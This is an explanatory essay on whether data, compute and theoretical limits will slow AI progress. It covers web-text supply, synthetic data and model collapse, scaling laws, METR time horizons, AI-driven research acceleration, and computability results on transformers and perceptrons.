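If the web has 100 trillion good tokens, about a fifth of the indexed total, the 2030 run would have to train on them about eight times. That would be equivalent to 670 trillion fresh tokens by the 2023 formula, but less than 460 trillion by Chai and Xiong's measure. Both figures are above the 300 trillion that could be enough for a larger model, although the 2026 experiments only tested models of up to 2 billion parameters, and the 2030 model would have 41 trillion.

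Researchers have also studied what a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used only 200 million tokens. With ordinary settings, adding parameters or passes over the text eventually made the model worse, because it fitted the quirks of its training text. They prevented this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one.

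They then trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than a single larger model because each model learns somewhat different patterns. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. Running many models at once takes a lot of computing power, but training one small model to imitate eight kept 83% of the benefit.

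In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a model on only 100 million tokens. They saved many versions of it during training and taught each new version partly from the predictions of the one before. After a total of 960 passes over the data, the combined versions did as well as a standard model would with about 12.9 times as much data.

These methods use more computing to make up for limited data, but some of that computing cannot run in parallel. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) finds that getting the best result possible with unlimited computing can require a prohibitive number of sequential training steps. At that point, signal delays would start to matter. Its tests go no further than 1.5 billion parameters and 3 billion tokens.

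### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Epoch AI estimates that the internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, these would add about 440 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the text of the indexed web contains. Audio would add at most 100 trillion.

The top of the 2030 range assumes much more. It starts from 2 quadrillion tokens of text and 4 quadrillion of images and video, and assumes that the total doubles by 2030, that developers discard 80% as low quality, and that they train on the rest ten times. This gives 24 quadrillion, which the study rounds to about 20. Another passage in the study gives the range as 450 trillion to 23 quadrillion, which fits the FLOP figures better. Ten passes look optimistic after the 2026 measurements. It is unclear how much video helps a model to write or reason, since researchers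 have done little work on how training on one kind of data improves performance on another.

Private text is plentiful too. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each have about a quadrillion tokens, and that training on this text would delay running out of data by about a year and a half. But training on people's messages would seriously violate their privacy, and rival companies control the data. Hiring writers would be too expensive as a general solution. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Paying experts for small amounts of specialised material makes more sense.

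Copyright may affect the quality of training data more than its quantity. Epoch AI expects most web text to remain available in practice, but the owners of books and news archives are better able to sue or demand payment.

### Text that models write

OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. A developer could train new models on such output, called synthetic data, if it were good enough.

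Epoch AI estimates how much computing it might take to train a model on text generated by another model. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its best existing one but has no new human text. The developer has the old model reason step by step, which takes ten times as much computing per answer. Epoch AI estimates that this makes the answers as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. The developer then trains the new model on these answers.

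With ten times the compute, the new model has about 3.2 times as many parameters as the old one. If the new model has N parameters, the old one has N/3.2. Each token of the final answer therefore costs

$$10 \times 2 \times \frac{N}{3.2} \approx 6N$$

Generating a token of synthetic data takes about as much compute as training on it, which requires 6N FLOP for a model with N parameters. This doubles the total compute, which a developer short of text might well accept. Epoch AI calls the calculation very speculative, since nobody had shown the technique working at scale in pretraining.

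The main objection is model collapse, the idea that models trained on the output of earlier models get steadily worse. The best-known warning is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature*. For example, suppose you fit a bell curve to the heights of 100 people, draw 100 new heights from the curve, fit another curve to those, and keep going. Over many rounds the curve narrows, so very tall and very short people disappear, and its centre drifts because each round adds sampling error.

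Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that such experiments discard the old data in every round. They trained a series of small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error rose from one generation to the next. When they kept the original stories and added each model's output to them, the error stayed level or fell. With a model that generates pictures of faces, the error still rose when they kept the old data, but much more slowly than when they replaced it.

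They proved a similar result for simple linear models. The batch from generation i makes up only 1/i of the pile, and its errors count as squares, so the generation adds error in proportion to 1/i². The sum cannot grow without limit:

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \cdots = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

If developers keep all the data, real and synthetic, the final model's error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model. Making the dataset larger is not enough by itself, since models trained on a growing set of purely synthetic text still got worse, only more slowly. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) also concludes that developers can avoid collapse by keeping all the data.

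*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It finds that adding synthetic data generally does harm unless its share of the mixture shrinks towards zero, and that the harm is greater for larger models when the synthetic data differ significantly from the real data. The two findings are compatible. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether the error grows without limit over the generations, while *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on a mixture with training on the same amount of purely real data, which is not an option for a developer who has run out of real data.

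Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research, some of which conflict. They consider the catastrophic versions avoidable under realistic conditions, but take seriously the risk that models lose rare material. For example, information about a minority language or an uncommon disease could gradually disappear from the data with little change in a model's average score.

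A developer would remove bad output before the next round of training, but none of the replacement experiments did. Learning from an earlier model can also help, as Mandal and colleagues found when they trained each version on both the original text and the previous version's predictions. Collapse is therefore a strong reason to preserve human text but much weaker evidence that synthetic data will fail.

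### Peak data and checkable problems

In December 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached peak data. He argued that computing power was still growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining as people knew it would end.

Whether that conflicts with a forecast of 2028 depends largely on which text one counts. Common Crawl, the public archive behind most open web datasets, has about 130 trillion tokens. If 10% to 40% is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, and Meta has already trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion. A developer could run out of good text that is easy to collect years before using up the whole web.

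Before Sutskever spoke, developers had already begun shifting effort to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked, and they put much more into it afterward. This training can require very little data from humans. Epoch AI cites an estimate for R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. By that estimate, R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human-provided problems and solutions, from which the model generated trillions of tokens of its own.

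This removes much of the shortage in mathematics and programming, where checking answers is easy. In other fields, a developer may have to use another model as the judge, and that model's mistakes limit the quality of the data. Researchers disagree about whether this training adds new abilities or only brings out those the model gained in pretraining.

Sutskever was largely right about where the next gains would come from. But pretraining did not end, and larger runs were still producing better models in 2026. Epoch AI concludes that human text may run out before 2030 but that data as a whole probably will not, if either synthetic data or images and video prove worth training on.

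### What a child shows

A critic might argue that running out of text is a symptom of a structural limit, because the way models learn requires too much of it. Large models already train on ten thousand to a million times as many words as a child hears, and the 2030 run would use about six million times as many as even the child who hears the most.

The ratio of a model's training data to a child's somewhat exaggerates how inefficiently the model learns, because a large model also learns law, chemistry and dozens of languages that no child knows. Evolution may also have given the child a head start by supplying a good starting structure and good rules for learning. It can't have supplied a library's worth of knowledge, because the human genome has about 3 billion letters, each carrying at most 2 bits, for a total of at most about 750 megabytes. If evolution did supply the structure and rules,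 AI developers need to find something comparable, which took evolution hundreds of millions of years.

The *If Anyone Builds It* site argues that brains prove learning is possible with far less data and energy. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so the 6 gigawatts that Epoch AI expected a 2030 training run to need would power 60 million people. The site adds that the field has often overcome obstacles by inventing new methods.

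This existence proof refutes the broadest structural claim, that general intelligence itself requires trillions of words. But because brains and transformers are different, the brain's efficiency is no evidence that adjusting a transformer's training could make it equally efficient. It also doesn't show when someone will invent a more efficient method, which could take two years or thirty. The site also cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, but Villalobos and colleagues note that nobody knows how much of that gain came from using less data.

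The fixed-data experiments are a more direct measure. Mandal and colleagues used 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, which is within the range that a child hears. Their best system correctly answered 49% of the questions in ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions where guessing would get about 25%. The gap in data between models and children is four to six factors of ten. A 12.9-fold saving in data closes only about one of those factors, and it took hundreds of passes over the text.

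Developers could get past the shortage without matching a child's data efficiency, however. If a 12.9-fold saving carried over to the 100 trillion good tokens on the web, they would do the work of more than a quadrillion, enough for the 2030 training run. The experiments behind these savings used at most a few billion tokens.

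## How much capability does extra computing buy?

A shortage of chips or electricity slows AI progress only as far as progress depends on computing. For pretraining, the Chinchilla law puts a number on that dependence. If a developer always divides the compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the law reduces to

$$L - E \propto C^{-ab/(a+b)}$$

L − E is the reducible error, the part of the loss that more parameters and text can remove. The corrected exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues give ab/(a+b) = 0.178, so tenfold compute multiplies the reducible error by 10^−0.178, a cut of about 34%. The original exponents from Hoffmann and colleagues give a cut of 30%. The two fits differ more over larger increases in compute. Halving the reducible error takes about 50 times the compute under the corrected fit and almost 90 times under the original one.

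Increasing compute 10,000-fold would remove 76% to 81% of the reducible error. That is the increase from GPT-4 to the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed the Chinchilla scaling law's division of compute between model size and data, but the error reduction at 2030 scale is still an extrapolation.

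### Why a 3% lower loss can matter

Most of the loss is E, so ten times the compute would have lowered Chinchilla's loss only from 1.97 to 1.92, less than 3%. But loss is a logarithm averaged over tokens, so small differences compound over the length of a text. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the larger model would give the actual wording nearly 200 times the probability. Much of that gain has to come from the few tokens that are hard to predict.

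Tasks also have thresholds, since one wrong line can make a whole program fail. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step wrong 2% of the time, with no chance to correct itself. The model succeeds on 13% of attempts. If the error rate per step falls by a third, the model succeeds on 26%, and if the rate falls by a third again, on 41%. These figures are only illustrative, because errors on a task need not fall in proportion to the reducible error.

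Epoch AI finds that once a task begins to show real progress with scaling, performance tends to keep improving predictably. Before that point a flat score reveals little. *AI in 2030* gave autonomously proving a substantial new theorem as an example of a task with little improvement so far. AI has since helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

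### How fast the time horizon doubles

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for several leading models:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or grew 3.3-fold a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months, or eightfold growth a year.

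Much of the difference depends on a few recent measurements. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set and METR had little evidence of its upper limit. The central estimates imply a doubling every 3.4 months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the figure for Opus 4.6 were 5 hours instead of the central estimate of 12, the doubling time would be 4.8 months, and if it were 66 hours, about 2 months. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

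The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. This made the trend steeper, although the models had not changed. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks were timed with people doing them, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

Even if time horizons were measured perfectly, equal proportional increases would not mean equal gains in capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,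 although both are tenfold gains. Progress from GPT-4 to o1 fell largely within the easier range, so the chart probably overstates it. Later models have had to improve in the harder range, where the same slope represents more progress.

On 20 November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The assessment includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models do worse where the work calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

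Some critics think the horizon was never a good measure of working ability. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR took its human times from a small, biased sample and that its tasks leave out much of what makes real work hard, such as dealing with other people. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's data on its own internal work. He finds that the length of task AI could complete there with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. These data cover only four months at one company, and staff may hand over messier work as models improve, which would keep the success rate down. Still, a forecast about jobs or research should start from evidence like Naam's, while METR's series is better suited to comparing models under fixed conditions.

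### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into a single score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, used Epoch's data to estimate how this score rises with training compute:

$$\Delta\text{ECI} \approx 6.5 \times \ln\!\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)$$

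A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points to a model's score on the index, and a hundredfold increase adds about 30. The relationship between the score and the logarithm of compute has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so steady progress on the index has required exponential growth in compute. However, newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so comparing models may overstate the effect of compute.

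Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Under the formula, a gain of that size would require 12 times the compute if methods stayed the same.

Progress at Anthropic has recently become faster. METR spent 11 weeks studying the company's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The evidence for a lasting change of pace depends on unreleased Anthropic models. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could argue for a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

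### Better methods as a substitute for chips

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. If efficiency triples, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. A model's ability depends on effective compute, which is actual compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency.

With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, the ECI formula gives about 10 points a year from compute and 7 from better methods. On these numbers, if compute stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, progress would continue at about 40% of its current pace.

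Estimates of how much algorithmic efficiency improves each year range from about threefold to 60-fold. Researchers infer this rate by working out how much ability increased, subtracting what the extra compute should have contributed, and crediting the rest to better methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with time horizons and find that the horizon grows roughly as effective compute to the power 0.454. For the horizon to grow 3.3-fold a year, effective compute must grow about 14-fold. Training compute grew about fourfold, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 for better methods. Their 95% interval runs from 2 to 37, so much of the apparent disagreement between estimates is within the error of this one.

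The estimates also measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues report a threefold yearly gain for pretraining alone. They also cite a tenfold estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI for the whole process, including later training stages. The highest figures, around 60-fold, describe how quickly the cost of catching up falls after some model has reached a given level. Latecomers can copy published methods or train on the leader's output, but neither helps the leader reach the next level.

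Scale makes a difference as well. Gundlach and colleagues, whose results Cunningham and colleagues discuss, found that efficiency in pretraining improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. An improvement that works only at large scale is of little use to someone who can't get more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

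In this model, improving algorithmic efficiency (A) raises capability only until A equals training compute (T). Beyond that point, capability stays at T² however good the methods become. The real limit is probably less strict, and developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they were planning large runs.

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress is progress in data, through better filtering and better material for the later stages of training. If he is right, a developer short of chips can still improve its models, but only as long as it can improve its data.

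### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning and inference both take a lot of computing for the ability they add, and he expects progress to slow from 2027. A model learns from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may generate many thousands of tokens and learn from them only whether the attempt succeeded. Longer reasoning at inference adds to the cost every time the model runs.

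Developers could expand reinforcement learning very quickly at first because it used a small part of total training compute. If it uses 1%, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total. Another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50, which takes two and a half years if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year. Once reinforcement learning is no longer a small share, its gains should slow to the pace at which developers can add chips.

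Epoch AI replies that the inference burden is temporary, because the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Its own figures give this some support. The growth in agentic capacity it reported in November 2026 means that each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agentic work as a year earlier. It also found that more reinforcement learning still produces more capable reasoning models.

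The reply works better for abilities that already exist than for new ones. Falling costs soon make last year's best performance affordable, but a developer that relies on longer reasoning for each new advance pays the high price again each time. METR's findings at Anthropic show no slowdown up to October 2026, though Ord's date had not yet arrived by then. His argument is also weaker if AI helps find cheaper training methods.

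### What happens if compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a model of how a compute slowdown would affect METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A. Efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

A positive β means that new improvements get harder to find as methods improve, and λ describes how much additional experiments help. If experimental compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at λ/β times that rate. The growth rate of the horizon is then

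$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{\text{compute}}$$

where γ is the 0.454 from above. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. With methods held fixed, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by only 2.8. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, and on that figure ten times the compute for both training and experiments would eventually multiply the horizon by nearly 8. Most of the benefit of more computing comes indirectly, through the better methods that it helps researchers to find.

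A check of γ used two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models differ in size but share the same methods. After an adjustment for how well each model divided its compute, a single slope explained 95% of the variation in the horizon within the groups of results. However, the horizon levelled off slightly for the largest models, and two families are weak evidence for a forecast that runs into the 2030s.

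That forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI then reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it reaches the same horizon seven years later than the trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to come after the slowdown. If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays grow, and a one-week horizon at 50% success would come seven years late instead of two.

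Accounting for human researchers in the model changes the result little. If compute growth halves while staff numbers keep growing at the same rate, growth in the horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

A month of work is about 167 hours, less than four doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, AI would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2028. At four months per doubling, it would reach them in spring 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. Because AI is starting so close to this milestone, a shortage of compute at the end of the decade might come too late to delay it, though the shortage would still delay longer and more reliable work.

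### Can automated researchers replace chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better methods. That assumption matters most if AI systems can do the research themselves. Labour and compute are substitutes if additional researchers can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. They are complements if every good idea still needs a large test run, in which case a million automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

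An attempt by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu to measure this from the way AI companies responded to changes in relative prices was inconclusive, Cunningham and colleagues report. Their own paper asks whether AI could keep accelerating with no growth at all in human labour or compute. Better methods produce a more capable model, which adds to research effort, which produces better methods. The acceleration sustains itself if the product of the links in this loop exceeds one:

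$$r \times s \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and s is the proportional increase in research effort from one additional ECI point. The 6.5 is the slope of the ECI against the logarithm of effective compute. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both tripled each year, so r is 1 and s must exceed about 0.15, which means each additional point must make research more than about 15% more productive.

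In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The company's models had by then gained about 16 points since early 2025, so the fourfold gain works out to 9% per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the gain per point has been rising.

The result depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. If efficiency improves tenfold a year and research effort still triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough. But research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower r and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running AI for internal coding had increased 100-fold in six months.

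A loop can also start strongly and then stall. Suppose two parts of a training process each use half the compute, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that part ends up needing no compute, the whole process becomes only twice as efficient. METR found a similar pattern when it set six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which volunteers had already made 82 improvements. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR put the cost of human work at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best AI system achieved a gain of about 1.5%. Depending on the model, AI was better value than human work only up to a budget of between $0 and $3,300.

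METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, Rodriguez reports. According to The Indian Express, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public version of the study, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

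These findings make it harder to argue that a lack of chips already prevents AI from speeding up research. They can't show that AI labour would make up for a fixed supply of chips, because Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year during the same period. Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies test this directly by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute and comparing their progress. They suggest that AI could replace the human researchers in the experiment to reduce its cost.

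## What do mathematical proofs say these models cannot compute?

A mathematical proof can show that a whole class of systems cannot do a task, however much data and computing they get. The proof applies only to systems that fit its definitions, and the history of neural networks includes a famous example of why this matters.

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the simple neural networks of the time. A single-layer perceptron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the sum is above a threshold, θ, and 0 otherwise. Such a network can't compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To get all four cases right, the weights w₁ and w₂ would have to satisfy

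$$0 \le \theta, \qquad w_1 > \theta, \qquad w_2 > \theta, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is zero or more, 2θ is at least θ, so the sum is above θ, which contradicts the last condition. No weights satisfy all the conditions, so training can't find any that do.

Adding one more layer removes the limit. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 0.5 (at least one input is on), and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5 (both are on). A third unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5, which gives the right answer in all four cases.

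The theorem is still true, but developers went on to build networks with many layers. Guerzhoy (2026) notes in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* that Minsky and Papert can also be read as making the broader claim that even networks with several layers could not handle complex functions at any practical size. The proof about exclusive-or does not support that claim.

### What a transformer can do in one pass

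A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it answers immediately, it takes no more sequential steps on a question of 10,000 tokens than on one of 10 tokens, although each layer does more work in parallel. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from earlier proofs, some their own, that such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC0.

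A problem is in TC0 if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. Each gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are on, which makes it a small perceptron. Addition, multiplication and sorting are all in TC0. The proof assumes that the transformer calculates with limited precision, keeping a number of digits that grows only with the logarithm of the input length. That many digits is enough to count positions in the text.

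Tracking a long series of rearrangements is probably outside TC0. Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone reads out a list of rearrangements, each of which may move all five. A person can find the final order by remembering the current one (there are 120 possibilities) and updating it after each instruction. Complexity theorists have proved that this task is as hard as any in NC1, a class whose circuits may get slowly deeper as the input grows. The task is therefore outside TC0 unless the two classes are the same, which few researchers expect but nobody has disproved. *Let Me Think!* (2025) gives another likely example, deciding whether two points in a network are connected.

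Early models struggled with such tasks in practice. Merrill and Sabharwal cite tests from 2023 in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 failed at problems modelled on these results.

But the theorem concerns lists of unlimited length, and a given transformer could handle long ones. It could combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for a thousand rearrangements. If each round took two layers, a model with 100 layers could in principle combine 2^50 of them, far more than it could ever take as input. When such a model fails on a short list, its training is a more likely cause than the limit the theorem proves. For some harder problems, such as working out everything that follows from a long list of if-then rules, nobody knows a comparable shortcut.

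### Writing out the steps

A model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers can overcome this limit. In the cups example, it can write down the current order after every rearrangement. Each new line depends only on the previous line and the next instruction, which a fixed number of layers can combine.

Merrill and Sabharwal extend the idea to any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. Their transformer has no tape, so for each step of the machine it writes one token that records the symbol written and the direction of movement. It finds the machine's current position by adding up the movements so far, and it reads the symbol there by looking back for the last token that records a write to that position. A computation of t steps therefore takes t tokens, plus the tokens of the answer.

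How much this adds depends on how many steps the model may write for an input of n tokens:

| Steps before the answer | Steps if n = 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | 10 | Little more, with no known task that benefits |
| About n | 1,000 | The cups, and any other task with a fixed number of possible states |
| About n² | 1 million | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
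| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Every problem in P, and no others |

P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of the input length, which includes most of what ordinary software does. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). The constructions idealise attention and slightly change the standard design, but they make it hard to argue that transformers are inherently unable to reason in sequence.

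*Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a result by Li and colleagues that written steps let a transformer solve inherently serial problems for which it would otherwise need proportionally more layers. But each step requires another pass through the model, so the remaining obstacle is the amount of computation. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a million steps would take about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, or 14 minutes on one H100 at full speed, not counting the work of looking back over the text. An input ten times longer would need a hundred times as many steps. Merrill and Sabharwal expect polynomially many passes through a large model to be impractical. A model that can write a short program and run it on an ordinary processor avoids most of this computation.

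These results also show only that some setting of the parameters would make the transformer solve the task, and training might never reach that setting. The limits are firmer in this respect, because they show that no setting would work, however the model is trained.

Guerzhoy finds that surprisingly many sceptical arguments about language models are really about this question of learning, even when they sound like claims about what a network can represent. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that neither GPT-2 nor any other model trained purely on text could complete "Three plus five equals". GPT-3, released the same year, could do such sums. Guerzhoy suspects that their intuition came from n-gram models, which predict the next word from a fixed number of preceding words. N-gram models provably cannot add arbitrary whole numbers, but that proof, like the one about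 the perceptron, applies only to the simpler system.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, meaning that the resources it takes grow disproportionately as situations become more complex.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she has time for. Each example pairs a situation, s, with something a person did in it. Situations are strings of n bits. She has to find a program, A, below a given size, that satisfies

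$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the set that a person might show in situation s, so the fraction is the chance that a random guess is human-like. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than some power of 1/n. For example, if only one of two possible behaviours is human-like and the margin is 1/n, the program would need to be right 51% of the time for situations of 100 bits.

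The other conditions also make Ingenia's task easier. Her examples contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone ever invents, and she needs to succeed only occasionally. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists.

Their proof uses a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable. The task is to decide, given a source of examples with yes-or-no answers, whether a short program predicts every answer or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could use it to train a program on these examples and test that program on fresh ones. A score clearly above chance would mean that the short program exists. That would solve an intractable problem quickly, so her fast learning method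 cannot exist.

From this, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that only seems human-like. They add that building one ability at a time wouldn't help, because combining the abilities would mean solving the same intractable problem.

Ingenia's examples come from people, while Hirahara's can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that a method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on Hirahara's examples. The proof shows only that no fast method learns from every possible source, which researchers have known since the 1980s. Some sources produce their answers with a cryptographic hash, a function whose output is designed to look random, but nobody has shown that human behaviour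 is like that.

The proof doesn't depend on anything specific to people, so it would also show that learning to recognise the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, is intractable. Computers have done that since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell whether an image is brighter than average grey. Van Rooij and colleagues say that real developers must face a task at least as hard as Ingenia's, because their idealised conditions make hers easier. But those conditions also allow every possible source of examples, which makes her task harder.

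This objection defeats the claim to a proof, and the journal that published the original has since published the reply. A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour and would have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to images, and a design suited to human behaviour might also exist. Guerzhoy considers whether some part of human behaviour could be unlearnable because people can carry out complicated algorithms. But people usually need pen and paper to do so, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps can learn the algorithms more easily.

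Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level intelligence. As with data efficiency, the example of children shows that a suitable inductive bias exists, but not that transformers have one.

### Gödel and the mathematician's insight

The philosopher J. R. Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, made an argument that would apply to every computer. It relies on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any fixed set of formal rules that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Roughly, the statement is "these rules cannot prove this statement."

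Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true and so can't be following those rules. Since a computer always follows some set of rules, they conclude that the mind is not a computer. *Mind Mechanism and Materialism* (2025), an essay against the computational theory of mind, cites them for the view that mathematical insight goes beyond anything an algorithm can do. Penrose proposes that the brain works by a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce.

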